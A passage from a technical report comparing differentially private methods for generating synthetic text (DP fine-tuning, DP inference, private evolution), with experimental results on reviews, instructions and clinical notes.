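| IMDB | 3 | 89.7% | 83.9% | 87.4% | 90.6% |
| IMDB | 1 | 88.6% | 79.1% | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| Yelp | ∞ | 97.6% | 95.9% | 93.9% | 96.4% |
| Yelp | 10 | 94.9% | 84.2% | 94.1% | 95.9% |
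| Yelp | 3 | 94.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 95.6% |
| Yelp | 1 | 94.3% | 84.1% | 94.1% | 95.5% |
| AG News | ∞ | 93.7% | 91.1% | 88.3% | 91.8% |
| AG News | 10 | 90.9% | 65.1% | 86.9% | 90.0% |
| AG News | 3 | 90.5% | 65.3% | 86.2% | 89.6% |
| AG News | 1 | 89.8% | 65.7% | 83.9% | 89.4% |

Under DP, LoRA produced the best synthetic text in every case, and full fine-tuning nearly always produced the worst, probably because it adds more noise. Clipping limits a gradient's length to C regardless of the number of parameters, but DP-SGD adds noise for each parameter separately, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Training 8 billion parameters instead of 20 million makes it 20 times as long. Prompt tuning adds even less noise than LoRA, but its 41,000 parameters may be too few to capture what the records are like. Kurakin and Ponomareva describe LoRA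 as a "sweet spot" between full fine-tuning and prompt tuning.

Kurakin and colleagues also changed training to count only the model's errors on the text after the prefix. In standard training, a model learns to predict the prefix too. This is unnecessary, because whoever generates the corpus always supplies the prefix, and it adds noise to how the model responds to it.

On IMDB and Yelp, classifiers trained on synthetic text from a generator fine-tuned with LoRA beat classifiers trained directly on the real reviews under DP. The synthetic text can't contain more information about the private reviews than the reviews themselves, but it also reflects what the generator learned from public text, and a classifier can train on it without any noise. A second experiment supports this explanation. At ε = 1, training on synthetic IMDB reviews instead of the real ones under DP raised accuracy by 1.4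 points for BERT, which had already learned from public text, and by 18.3 points, from 69.3% to 87.6%, for a small network that started with no knowledge of language.

These scores are impressive, but the tasks are easy. A model trained on public web text can already imitate praise and criticism of films, so it needs little from the private reviews. The ε values are also somewhat optimistic. They cover only one training run, not the search for good settings, and the calculation assumed that the software sampled each batch at random, when it shuffled the data instead. Google has since used the method to make training data for a safety classifier that runs on phones.

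### A small generator with a list of topics

Many data holders lack the resources to fine-tune models with billions of parameters, so Tan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried a generator with only 140 million in *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs*. They prepared it using only public data. A program sorted Wikipedia into 1,300 topics and described each with ten keywords. They then trained the generator to write documents from short descriptions, using 430 million pairs of descriptions and web documents.

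The data holder uses the private records twice. First, it assigns each record to its nearest topic, counts the records in each topic, and adds noise to the counts. It then fine-tunes the generator on the records with DP, using the keywords of each record's topic as the prefix. It produces the corpus by sampling from each topic in proportion to the noisy counts. Because the counts capture what the records are about, the generator has to learn only how people write about each topic.

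Tan and colleagues compared this with DP fine-tuning of a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many. At ε = 1, classifiers trained on the small generator's text predicted the scores of academic paper reviews with 46.2% accuracy, compared with 45.4% for full fine-tuning of the large model. On Yelp ratings, accuracy was 67.7% with the small generator and 68.2% with the large model. Yelp is a weak test, however, because every method compared scored between 66% and 69% at that ε.

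Predicting the next word in real text is harder, because the synthetic corpus has to reproduce the wording of the records as well as their labels. A model trained on the small generator's text predicted 36.7% of words in medical abstracts correctly at ε = 1, compared with 39.7% for the large generator and 28.5% for an ordinary generator as small as the first. The large generator might have done better with a larger batch size, which Tan and colleagues cut from 4,096 to 256 to save computing. Full fine-tuning of the large generator also beat LoRA on this test, by 39.7% to 37.9%, so the advantage Kurakin and colleagues found for LoRA doesn't hold for every model and task.

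The topics and the preparation on public data matter mainly because of the noise that DP adds. Tan and colleagues measured their effect using perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. At ε = 1, perplexity was 573 for a model trained on the plain small generator's output. Adding keywords cut it to 292, and adding the public preparation cut it to 126. Without DP, the same two changes only reduced it from 63 to 48.

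Some of the text was still poor. One synthetic abstract, made at the weaker setting of ε = 4, described a study of "the clinical manifestations of cardiovascular problems with the introduction of a biocontrol", which is grammatical but means very little. A developer could learn the style of medical abstracts from such text, but could not rely on it for medical facts.

### Synthetic requests to AI assistants

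Companies that run chatbots want to train them on the kinds of requests people make. They often pay contractors to read real requests and write good answers, so private details can leak before training begins. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) proposed giving the contractors synthetic requests instead.

They used LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA, an open model from Meta, with 13 billion parameters, on 180,000 real requests to chatbots at ε = 5.94. They then sampled a million synthetic requests. These differed from the real ones in their mix of subjects, so Yu and colleagues corrected the mix with a second step called resampling:

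1. Sort the synthetic requests into 1,000 groups of similar ones.
2. Let each real request cast one vote for the group it most resembles.
3. Add noise with a standard deviation of 10 votes to each group's total.
4. Keep synthetic requests from each group in proportion to its noisy total.

Resampling uses very little of the privacy budget. The groups received 180 votes on average, so noise of 10 votes hardly affected the larger ones, and the whole process had a total ε of 5.98. A data holder with a little privacy budget left can therefore benefit from using it for resampling.

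Yu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the synthetic requests and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the answers. GPT-4 then compared this model's replies with those of a model trained on a public set of instructions. The model trained on synthetic requests won 62.7% of comparisons before resampling and 67.8% after. A model trained on the real requests without privacy protection won 68.9%, so resampling closed most of the gap. Even at ε = 2.91, a model trained on resampled requests won 65.6%, more than the model trained on the original synthetic requests at ε = 5.94.

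Training directly on the real requests under DP gave only 60.7%. DP-SGD then also has to protect the answers, which depend on the private requests and are usually much longer, whereas answers to synthetic requests need no protection. Yu and colleagues also used the synthetic requests for reinforcement learning, where a model is trained using a second model's scores of its replies. The scores rose much as they did with real requests.

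These results are the most relevant so far for AI developers, but the privacy guarantee covers each request separately rather than each user. Resampling also can't add text that the generator didn't produce. When Tan and colleagues applied resampling to the output of two ordinary small generators trained on medical abstracts, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in most cases.

### Results from 2026

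Newer base models have not made DP fine-tuning reliably better. In *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation*, Pang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) applied DP-SGD with LoRA to two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. These models start with a blank passage and fill in words over several rounds, whereas most language models write from left to right. The tests used medical abstracts and also reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The reviews came out after the models did, so they could not have been in the models' pretraining data.

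Pang and colleagues compared fine-tuning with their own method, which leaves the model unchanged. It converts each record into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar records, and adds noise to the centre of each group. It then steers the model towards text close in meaning to one of these centres. At ε = 1, a model trained on medical abstracts generated this way predicted the next word correctly 32.7% of the time when LLaDA was the generator and 32.9% when Dream was. With abstracts from fine-tuned generators, the figures were 25.5% and 25.2%, and with the real abstracts, 34.6%. On the conference reviews, the new method did better with LLaDA, and fine-tuning did very slightly better with Dream.

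This is a strong result for the new method, but it doesn't prove that fine-tuning is worse. In the same comparison, DP fine-tuning of GPT-2 Large, a much smaller model from 2019, scored 31.1% on the abstracts, so diffusion models may be poorly suited to DP-SGD. Each method also generated only 2,000 texts. A fine-tuned generator can produce any number, and Tan and colleagues, who used 400,000, found that their results kept improving as the corpus grew.

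*DP-RFT* (2026) still trains the model, but uses reinforcement learning. The model writes documents in response to prompts that contain only public information about the collection, such as likely topics and lengths. It then learns from a reward that depends on the private documents and has its own DP protection.

### What fine-tuning requires

Most of the datasets in these experiments were much larger than the hospital group's, which barely reaches the tens of thousands of privacy units that DP fine-tuning typically needs. IMDB is the closest in size, with 25,000 training reviews, but classifying a review as positive or negative requires far less detail than writing a realistic discharge summary. The group's synthetic notes might capture the style and common subjects of the real ones, but they probably wouldn't cover unusual cases.

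The data holder also needs the model's weights, because DP-SGD changes them. Microsoft's *The Crossroads of Innovation and Privacy* notes that some of the most powerful models are proprietary, so outsiders can't train them this way. A hospital would normally have to use an open model, unless the company that owns a better one agreed to run the training.

The other main drawback of DP-SGD is the extra computing it requires. Ordinary training needs only the combined gradient for a batch, but DP-SGD has to measure and clip each example's gradient separately, which takes more time and memory. Large batches increase the computing required. Engineers can split a batch into pieces that fit in memory and combine the results before each update, and a technique called ghost clipping avoids storing every gradient. The computing is manageable at a modest scale. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in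 Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning each model took about 24 hours on one A100, a common data-centre chip. Ponomareva and colleagues say that fitting DP-SGD into existing training software also takes considerable engineering work.

### How packing can change the privacy unit

DP-SGD protects whatever the software treats as one example. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), this is generally one row in a batch, a sequence of tokens up to some fixed length. A row does not necessarily correspond to a document, let alone a person. If the limit is 512 tokens and the software cuts a 2,000-token note into four rows, a guarantee of ε = 1 per row becomes ε = 4 for the note.

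Short documents cause a different problem because training software often joins several into one row to avoid wasting space, a practice called packing. If a row holds notes from three patients, removing one patient's note changes the row's contents but leaves the row in place. The clipped gradient can then change by as much as 2C, twice the change the noise was calculated to cover.

The problem is worse if the software joins all the notes into one stream and cuts it every 1,024 tokens. Removing one note then shifts every later cut, so thousands of rows change and the calculation no longer gives the patient any useful guarantee. The software still reports the same ε because it counts rows and doesn't track which notes belong to which patient.

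The simplest safeguard is to turn packing off so that each note gets its own row, although this wastes space. Protecting patients rather than notes also requires a cap on each patient's rows, which can remove a lot of text. In *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024), the Enron email collection had 240,173 training records from about 18,000 senders. Half of the senders had at most two records each, but one had 5,049. A limit of two records per sender would discard at least 85% of the collection.

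Papers also differ in the unit of text they protect, so the same ε can mean different things. Yue and colleagues protected individual reviews of up to 128 tokens, and Kurakin and colleagues protected reviews of up to 512. VaultGemma, which Google trained under DP from the start, protects sequences of 1,024 tokens that may contain several documents or part of one. Ponomareva and colleagues consider it largely meaningless to compare the quality of synthetic text across such units. If a hospital wants to promise its patients ε = 3, a published result at ε = 3 isn't evidence of the quality it will get unless that experiment also protected everything each person wrote.

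## Experiments with methods that do not train a model on the records

DP-SGD requires access to a model's weights. Two other approaches leave the model unchanged. DP inference puts the records in the model's prompts and limits how much any one record can affect each word the model writes. Private evolution uses the records only to choose among texts the model has already written, so the model never reads the records.

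### DP inference, one token at a time

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. If hospital staff showed it one patient's note and asked for a similar one, the result might repeat the patient's diagnosis. DP inference runs the same request on hundreds of notes in parallel, each in its own prompt, and combines the predictions into a single text.

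Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, were the first to get thousands of texts out of this idea. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the records at random into separate batches of, say, 250 notes.
2. Put each note in the batch into its own prompt, with a request for another text like it.
3. Run the model on all 250 prompts, which gives 250 lists of scores for the next token.
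4. Clip each list. Shift the scores so that the highest equals a limit c, then raise any score below −c to −c.
5. Average the clipped lists, divide by a number τ called the temperature, and draw one token from the resulting probabilities. A higher temperature makes the draw more random.
6. Add that token to the end of every prompt and go back to step 3.

The method adds no separate noise in these steps, because the random draw already provides the uncertainty that DP requires. In a batch of s notes, one note can change an average score by at most c/s. Each token therefore has a privacy cost of

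ρ = ½ × (c / (s × τ))².

The privacy losses from the tokens in a batch add up, and their total, ρ, converts to ε by the formula ε = ρ + √(4ρ × ln(1/δ)). Amin and colleagues got good text with c = 10, τ = 2 and s = 250, which makes ρ = 0.0002 per token. At δ = 0.000001, ε is about 1.1 for 100 tokens and about 2.2 for 400.

Each patient's note is in only one batch, so the ε for the whole corpus is the same as for one batch. With one note from each of its 20,000 patients, the hospital group would have 80 batches, each yielding only one text of 100 tokens at ε = 1.1. Doubling the batch size would allow four times as many tokens per batch at the same ε. There would be half as many batches, so total output would double. Computation would quadruple, because each token would take 500 runs of the model, twice as many as before.

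An earlier method by Xinyu Tang and colleagues produced fewer than ten texts at reasonable values of ε. It added Gaussian noise to the probability of every token, although only the chosen token appears in the output. Amin and colleagues calculate that matching their own method's privacy this way would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.2 on every probability. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the chance of generating 30 tokens in a row without a corrupted one would be below 1%.

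The researchers used Gemma 1.1 2B, a small open model from Google, with batches of 127 to 2,047 records. They generated between 2,500 texts (film reviews at ε = 1) and 200,000 (Yelp reviews at ε = 10). In one test, they gave a GPT-3 model synthetic news articles as worked examples and asked it to sort real articles by topic. The model was right 78.7% of the time with 64 synthetic articles made at ε = 1, 84.7% with 64 real articles, and 75.3% with four real articles.

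DP inference did especially well with few records. With only 1,024 private news articles, 16 synthetic examples made by DP inference at ε = 1 gave 80.1% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for examples from a much larger model fine-tuned with LoRA under DP on the same articles. The privacy guarantee for fine-tuning has to cover every text the model might write, whereas the guarantee for DP inference has to cover only the texts it produces.

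### Saving budget with a public model

Many tokens are predictable without any private information. After "The patient was discharged", the next word is probably "home" or "on", whoever the patient was. Amin and colleagues run one more prompt, which contains no record, to get a public prediction. At each step, they measure how far the average private prediction is from the public one and add noise to the distance. If the noisy distance is below a threshold, they draw the token from the public prediction. Under the sparse vector technique, which this check uses, only tokens drawn from the private predictions count toward the privacy loss.

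The public prompt helps most when the text has a fixed format. In a test at ε = 1, Amin and colleagues generated film records in JSON, which computers can read only if every bracket and comma is in place. Adding the public prompt raised the number of records from 94 to 893 and the share that were readable from 81% to 96%.

Specialised writing may benefit far less. *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark for private text generation, reports an attempt to copy PsyTAR, a collection of patients' reviews of psychiatric drugs, with a method of this kind. About 90% of the tokens had to come from the private predictions, and the privacy budget ran out before there was enough text to represent the collection. The researchers had also lowered the temperature to 0.5 to get coherent text. By the formula above, each private token then uses 16 times as much of the budget as it would at a temperature of 2.

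*InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) makes better use of the public prediction by clipping only the difference between each private score and the corresponding public one. A model's scores mostly reflect grammar and general knowledge, which need no protection. In the paper's tests on hospital notes, over 95% of these differences were smaller than about 1, while clipping the full scores required a limit of about 8. A limit one-eighth as large allows a batch one-eighth as large with the same privacy guarantee.

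InvisibleInk also restricts each draw to tokens to which the public model assigns a fairly high probability, plus a small margin for words that are more common in the private records. This keeps out the nonsense that can appear when a method can select any token in a huge vocabulary.

Vinod and colleagues tested InvisibleInk on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of de-identified hospital records. At ε = 10, they generated 1,000 summaries of up to 500 tokens each, using an open model with 1.1 billion parameters. They scored the results with MAUVE, which measures how closely two collections of text match, up to a maximum of 100%. InvisibleInk scored 71% to 74% with 8 to 16 runs of the model per token. The 2024 method needed 64 to 128 runs to score 70% to 72%, and with batches of 31 or fewer it used up its privacy budget without producing any text.

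However, the same small model had a MAUVE score of 68.6% when it wrote discharge summaries without seeing any patient notes, so the private notes added only about three to five points. MAUVE may miss medical details that matter to a developer, but this result is weak evidence that the synthetic summaries contained much information specific to the hospital.

### Grouping similar records

Averaging is also a problem when the records in a batch differ. With notes about a birth, a broken wrist and a heart attack, the combined prediction may describe none of them well. In *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025) tried putting similar records in the same batch.

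Finding the groups under DP is hard because the methods add noise to lists of hundreds of numbers. When the researchers used one such method to look for 500 groups, it found fewer than ten usable ones. They took their groups from Wikipedia text instead, which used none of the privacy budget. They then counted the private records in each group, adding noise to the counts, which used only about 0.1 of the ε. They kept the groups with the highest counts and assigned every record to the nearest one.

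On news articles at ε = 10, the 2024 method had a MAUVE score of 16%, compared with 87% for two samples of real articles. Two simple changes raised the score to 63%: using a version of the model that Google had not trained to follow instructions, and putting two records in each prompt. Grouping raised it further to 69%. The accuracy of a classifier trained on the synthetic articles rose from 70.4% to 85.5%. A classifier trained on the output of Kurakin and colleagues' LoRA generator, which was four times as large, reached 90.0% at the same ε.

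Classifier accuracy can reveal little about the text, as results on Yelp reviews show. The same changes raised the MAUVE score from 14% to 45%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 91.5% to 90.6%. Vinod and colleagues found something similar with another method, whose synthetic reviews averaged 30 tokens or fewer. A classifier trained on these short reviews still picked the correct business category out of ten 57% of the time, presumably from keywords.

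The 2025 paper also replaces the average in step 5 with the median. If most of the prompts in a batch give a token nearly the same score, removing one record barely moves the median, so the privacy loss is small. On the news articles, this method produced text of similar quality at a reported ε of 2.5 instead of 10. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an ordinary ε holds for any input and is known in advance, while the median-based ε depends on the records and the text that came out. The hospital group couldn't promise it to patients beforehand, and publishing it afterwards could reveal something about the notes.

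### Private evolution, round by round

DP inference requires the model's scores for every possible next token, which many commercial services don't provide. Private evolution requires only finished output. Lin, Gopi and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1*, introduced it for images, and Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*, adapted it to text. The text version has these steps:

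1. Ask a model to write several times as many texts as the final corpus needs, using only public knowledge of what the records are like.
2. Use an embedding model to convert every text and every private record into a list of numbers, so that items with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. Let each private record cast one vote for the text closest to it.
4. Add Gaussian noise to each text's total.
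5. Keep the texts with the highest noisy totals.
6. Ask the model to rewrite each of these several times, by rephrasing it or by filling in words that the software has blanked out. Put the originals and the new versions into the next round, and return to step 2.

Take 1,000 patients with one note each, six candidate texts and room to keep three. As in the earlier voting example, there are ten rounds at a total of ε = 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of 12 votes. One round might go like this:

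| Candidate text | True votes | Noise | Noisy total | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest pain, normal tests, sent home | 412 | −9 | 403 | Kept |
| Hip fracture after a fall | 301 | +14 | 315 | Kept |
| Pneumonia treated with antibiotics | 248 | +3 | 251 | Kept |
| Child with an asthma attack | 31 | −13 | 18 | Dropped |
| Rash after starting a new drug | 5 | +17 | 22 | Dropped |
| Routine eye test | 3 | −7 | −4 | Dropped |

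The model now rewrites the three winners. One version of the chest pain text might describe a man with diabetes and another a woman whose pain began while running. In the next round, the 412 votes for the original are split among these versions, so the texts gradually become more like the common kinds of note. The noise doesn't change which texts win here, but it can easily reorder the rest. If the model had kept a fourth text, it would have been the rash instead of the asthma attack, even though the rash received only a sixth as many votes. Noise of this size reverses that pair about 6% of the time.

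Real runs have thousands of candidates, which spreads the votes thinly. If the hospital group wanted 2,000 synthetic notes and each round included six rewrites of every note, there would be 14,000 candidates. The 20,000 patients' votes would then average 1.4 per candidate, against noise of 12. A few popular texts could still stand out, but chance would decide most of the selection. Ponomareva and colleagues warn about this problem when the collection is small and the output is large.

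The privacy accounting is simple because adding or removing one record changes one total by one vote per round. If patients have several notes each, staff can scale down the votes so that no patient has more influence than one vote. If the hospital runs the embedding model itself, the company that runs the language model doesn't see the notes. It receives only texts that its own model wrote and that were chosen by noisy vote. With DP inference, by contrast, the prompts contain the actual notes, so the hospital must either run the model on its own computers or trust the provider with the notes.

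### Results for images and text

Lin and colleagues first treated CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, as private. They used an image model trained on ImageNet, a public collection of similar photographs. At ε = 0.67, private evolution matched the image quality that the best earlier method, DP fine-tuning, reached only at ε = 32. It also produced recognisable pictures of two of the researchers' cats from only 100 photographs of each.

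Private evolution did worse on 302,436 microscope images of lymph nodes, which look nothing like the images in ImageNet. A classifier trained on the synthetic images detected cancer with 80.3% accuracy at ε = 10, compared with 91.1% for DP fine-tuning. Unlike fine-tuning, private evolution can't teach the model anything new, so it can only select from what the model can already produce.

Xie and colleagues ran their text experiments on Yelp reviews, 8,396 reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and 75,316 medical abstracts. They chose conference reviews and abstracts published after the main models were trained. The table shows the accuracy on real text of models trained on each synthetic corpus. The first three columns of results are at ε = 1. The last column gives the accuracy of models trained on GPT-3.5's initial texts, before any private records were used to select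 among them.

| Task | DP fine-tuning, GPT-2 Large | Private evolution, GPT-2 Large | Private evolution, GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, no private records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp: star rating | 68.7% | 66.5% | 66.8% | 62.3% |
| Conference reviews: research area | 38.6% | 38.1% | 41.9% | 34.4% |
| Conference reviews: recommendation | 32.1% | 32.0% | 43.1% | 42.0% |
| Medical abstracts: next word | 31.1% | 27.2% | 32.4% | 31.9% |

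When both methods used GPT-2 Large, fine-tuning was better on every task, though sometimes by very little. Private evolution beat fine-tuning on three of the four tasks when it used GPT-3.5, which outsiders can't fine-tune under DP. Being able to use GPT-3.5 is an advantage, but the improvement owes more to that model than to the private records. On medical abstracts, the records added only half a percentage point to what GPT-3.5 achieved alone. They helped most with the research areas, adding 7.5 points.

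The comparison also puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because each method supplied only 2,000 abstracts, and Tan and colleagues got better results from much larger corpora. Xie and colleagues found that private evolution also improves with more texts, but they tried at most 5,000 abstracts.

Private evolution can take much less computing time than DP fine-tuning. Producing 100,000 Yelp reviews with GPT-2 Large took 1,764 hours of DP fine-tuning on one type of graphics chip, plus seven hours to write the reviews. Private evolution took 27 hours with one rewrite per text and 139 hours with six.

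In Vinod and colleagues' tests on the MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, InvisibleInk beat private evolution at every privacy level they tried. In early experiments on Yelp reviews, the two methods were about equal. The researchers' explanation is that private evolution relies on rewriting, which works best when the model has already seen a lot of similar text, as it has with restaurant reviews.

Someone also has to write the prompts. Xie and colleagues asked for Yelp reviews of particular kinds of business, such as steakhouses, and knew what a conference review normally contains. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that writing prompts is much harder when nobody is allowed to read the records.

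### Variants

For images, researchers have run private evolution with candidates from simulators and existing public datasets as well as from generative models. A simulator can be useful if it depicts the subject better than any available model, but an equivalent for clinical notes is less obvious.

Other variants do train the model, but not on the records. Hou and colleagues (2025) compare texts written from the same prompt and train the model to write more like the ones that got more votes. Because the votes are already private, this training needs no further protection. *DP-RFT* also trains the model, using its privately computed reward. These methods could help when the model's first attempts are far from the real records, but they need access to the model's weights, which private evolution was meant to avoid.

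The guided diffusion method of Pang and colleagues replaces the votes with noisy averages of similar records. All the privacy loss occurs before text generation starts, so the data holder can generate any amount of text without further loss. At ε = 1, models trained on its synthetic medical abstracts predicted the next word with up to 32.9% accuracy, compared with 32.4% for Xie and colleagues' version of private evolution with GPT-3.5. The two papers appear to have used the same test, because their scores for real abstracts match, as do their scores for fine-tuned GPT-2 Large. The half-point difference is too small to establish which method is better.

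### Choosing between the three approaches

Ponomareva and colleagues compare the three approaches in their 2026 guide:

| | DP fine-tuning | DP inference | Private evolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 5,000 records | Not recommended | Not recommended | Preferred |
| More than 10,000 records | Preferred | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Access to the model | Weights | Scores for each next token | Finished text only |
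| ε around 10 | Preferred | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| ε below 1 | Not recommended | Not recommended | Preferred |
| Amount of output | Unlimited | About 25 texts of 200 tokens from 1,000 records at ε = 10 | Up to about the number of records |
| Copes with records unlike the model's pretraining data | Well | Moderately | Poorly |
| Time to the first text | Long | Short | Medium |

They consider fine-tuning the best choice for most data holders, because poor quality is usually the reason people don't use synthetic data. They see DP inference mainly as a way to make quick prototypes and short texts. It is also the only one of the three that lets staff compare each synthetic text directly with the records behind it. None of the approaches has been shown to work well for long documents, since most experiments generate no more than a few hundred tokens.

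Some experiments don't fit this ranking. The guide advises against DP inference for fewer than 5,000 records, but DP inference beat fine-tuning on 1,024 news articles, and InvisibleInk generated texts of up to 500 tokens from 1,013 court cases. Neither result shows that DP inference would beat private evolution on such small collections. The guide recommends InvisibleInk's clipping as an improvement, so its low ranking of DP inference may partly reflect older versions of the method.

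The guide favors fine-tuning on large collections, but newer results from Pang and colleagues cast doubt on that advice. Fine-tuning might again perform better with a larger synthetic corpus.

The approaches can also work together. For a total ε of 10, Ponomareva and colleagues suggest using 9 to fine-tune a generator and the remaining 1 to select the best of its texts by a vote based on the private records.

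By the guide's criteria, the hospital group's 20,000 patients are enough for fine-tuning at an ε of around 10. If the group's board insisted on an ε below 1, the guide would recommend private evolution, even though clinical notes are the kind of text that public models have seen least.

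## Tests on medical and other specialised text

Most experiments with private text generators use reviews, news or published abstracts, which are already common in the data used to pretrain models. Sun, Zahid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text* that general text such as reviews also lacks the jargon and local conventions of specialised records, such as one hospital's way of coding diagnoses.

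Sun and colleagues tested two generators on five collections of medical, financial and legal text. At ε values from 0.5 to 4, classifiers trained on the synthetic text scored on average about half as well as those trained on the real text. Raising ε made little difference to that average.

### Nine specialised collections

*SynBench*, a larger benchmark by many of the same researchers, covers nine collections and four generators. The table shows results for DP fine-tuning and private evolution, both using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The scores are micro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed labels and wrong ones. Each row uses whichever classifier did best on the real text, and the last column gives the score for always choosing the most common answer.

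| Collection | Records | Real text | Fine-tuning, no DP | Fine-tuning, ε = 4 | Private evolution, ε = 4 | Most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer research sentences (HoC) | 10,301 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 16.8 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Discharge summaries on obesity (N2C2'08) | 620 | 87.4 | 75.5 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 53.2 |
| Patients' drug reviews (PsyTAR) | 5,102 | 82.1 | 71.3 | 43.1 | 61.3 | 41.8 |
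| Discharge summaries (MIMIC) | 4,971 | 76.3 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 64.9 | 52.5 |
| Short financial news | 3,876 | 92.0 | 81.4 | 56.5 | 53.4 | 41.1 |
| Long financial news | 5,620 | 91.1 | 80.4 | 66.4 | 48.5 | 50.2 |
| Financial tweets | 9,543 | 88.9 | 86.6 | 71.0 | 67.1 | 65.6 |
| Refugee cases | 7,999 | 65.6 | 58.3 | 30.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| EU laws | 4,942 | 89.9 | 63.4 | 35.9 | 57.3 | 36.1 |

Fine-tuning lost 2 to 27 points even without DP, and adding DP at ε = 4 reduced scores by a further 7 to 36. On Yue and colleagues' restaurant reviews, the total loss was small and DP accounted for less than half of it. The difference is probably due largely to dataset size, since Yue and colleagues had 1.9 million reviews and none of these collections has much more than 10,000 records.

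The other two generators were no more reliable. A diffusion model did best on the obesity summaries, scoring 65.6, but at strict privacy settings it sometimes produced only empty or random strings. EPSVec, which steers a model by adding a privately computed direction to its internal activity, scored 71.2 on the short financial news. On the refugee cases, no classifier trained on any generator's DP text was significantly better than always choosing the most common answer.

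Larger generators, with 3 or 8 billion parameters, did not consistently help under DP. All of these models date from 2024 and are small by present standards, so a current model might do better, especially with private evolution.

### Rare conditions and specific details

The hospital group has more records than any of these collections, so studies of larger collections are a better guide. Ramesh, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains*, used MIMIC-III, a collection of de-identified notes on more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital. They fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters at ε = 8, then trained classifiers on its synthetic notes to predict which of the most common diagnosis codes applied to real notes. The table shows scores out of 100, first for all predictions together and then with every code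 counted equally.

| Codes to predict | All predictions: real notes | No DP | ε = 8 | Codes counted equally: real notes | No DP | ε = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 89 | 87 | 85 | 90 | 87 | 85 |
| 5 | 77 | 75 | 68 | 75 | 73 | 60 |
| 10 | 70 | 66 | 54 | 67 | 61 | 40 |

With three codes, the synthetic notes were nearly as good as the real ones. With ten, the score fell by 16 points overall and by 27 when every code counted equally, so the drop was largest for the less common codes. Even those are common conditions, because the test used only the ten most frequent of the collection's more than 5,000 codes.

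Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*, examined a large part of MIMIC-IV and found that more than half of the notes included a clinical term that appeared in no other note. In sections such as medication, over 96% of notes had a unique combination of terms. Differentially private synthetic notes can list typical drugs and doses but can't reliably preserve these unusual combinations.

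Synthetic text can reproduce specific terms poorly even when it preserves a collection's general subject. *SynBench* compares how often drugs, conditions and other named items appear in real and synthetic text, using a measure of mismatch that is zero for identical distributions. For the obesity summaries, the mismatch was 0.90 between two sets of real notes, 2.34 for synthetic notes from fine-tuning without DP, and 9.07 for those from fine-tuning with DP at ε = 4.

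### Long and consistent documents

A classifier can often find the right diagnosis from a few keywords, even in a note that contradicts itself. Ramesh and colleagues therefore also used synthetic notes to train models for coreference resolution, which means working out which words refer to the same person or thing. The score was 55 with real notes and 44 with synthetic notes, whether or not the generator used DP, so the incoherence came mostly from the generator rather than the privacy noise. The score was 59 with synthetic notes from a medical model with 7 billion parameters, which was given real notes in its prompt without any DP. Better generators may solve much of this problem.

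Long documents are harder to synthesise, so Wu and colleagues' method, Term2Note, divides each discharge note into up to six sections and extracts the medical terms from each. It then fine-tunes a small language model under DP to write one section at a time from a list of terms. Because real lists of terms could identify patients, the method can also add noise to them. It generates several versions of each note and keeps the one that a medical language model scores as most natural.

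Wu and colleagues trained Term2Note on 122,000 full-length MIMIC-IV notes. At ε = 8, with the terms also protected, its synthetic notes had a MAUVE score of 37%. Ordinary DP fine-tuning scored 2% and private evolution 1%, even though both had the advantage of using real diagnosis codes without protection. Most of Term2Note's improvement came from dividing the notes into sections. In a version that used unprotected labels, writing each note in one pass reduced the score from 53% to 2%.

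It is less clear how useful the notes are. Classifiers that assigned real notes to 20 broad groups of diagnoses scored 57.0 after training on real notes and 51.9 after training on Term2Note's at ε = 2. But classifiers trained on text from ordinary DP fine-tuning scored 51.1 at the same ε, even though that text had a MAUVE score of only 1%. Wu and colleagues had only 204 notes for training and testing these classifiers, so the test was probably too weak to distinguish good notes from bad ones.

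In 412 comparisons of pairs of notes, three physicians strongly preferred Term2Note's output to that of private evolution. Two physicians also each checked 20 Term2Note notes, generated at ε = 5, for clinical problems, and one of them found problems in 55% of the notes. Problems noted in the reviews included conflicting medications, missing sections and faulty clinical reasoning. One note described omeprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, as an antibiotic. A developer could use such notes to teach a model how discharge summaries are organised, but would need to check any medical facts in them.

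Term2Note's privacy guarantee covers individual notes rather than patients. Wu and colleagues also used MIMIC-III to train the component that writes lists of terms, treating it as public data even though it comes from the same hospital as MIMIC-IV. Few hospitals could treat some of their own notes as public, but replacing MIMIC-III with published case summaries gave similar results.

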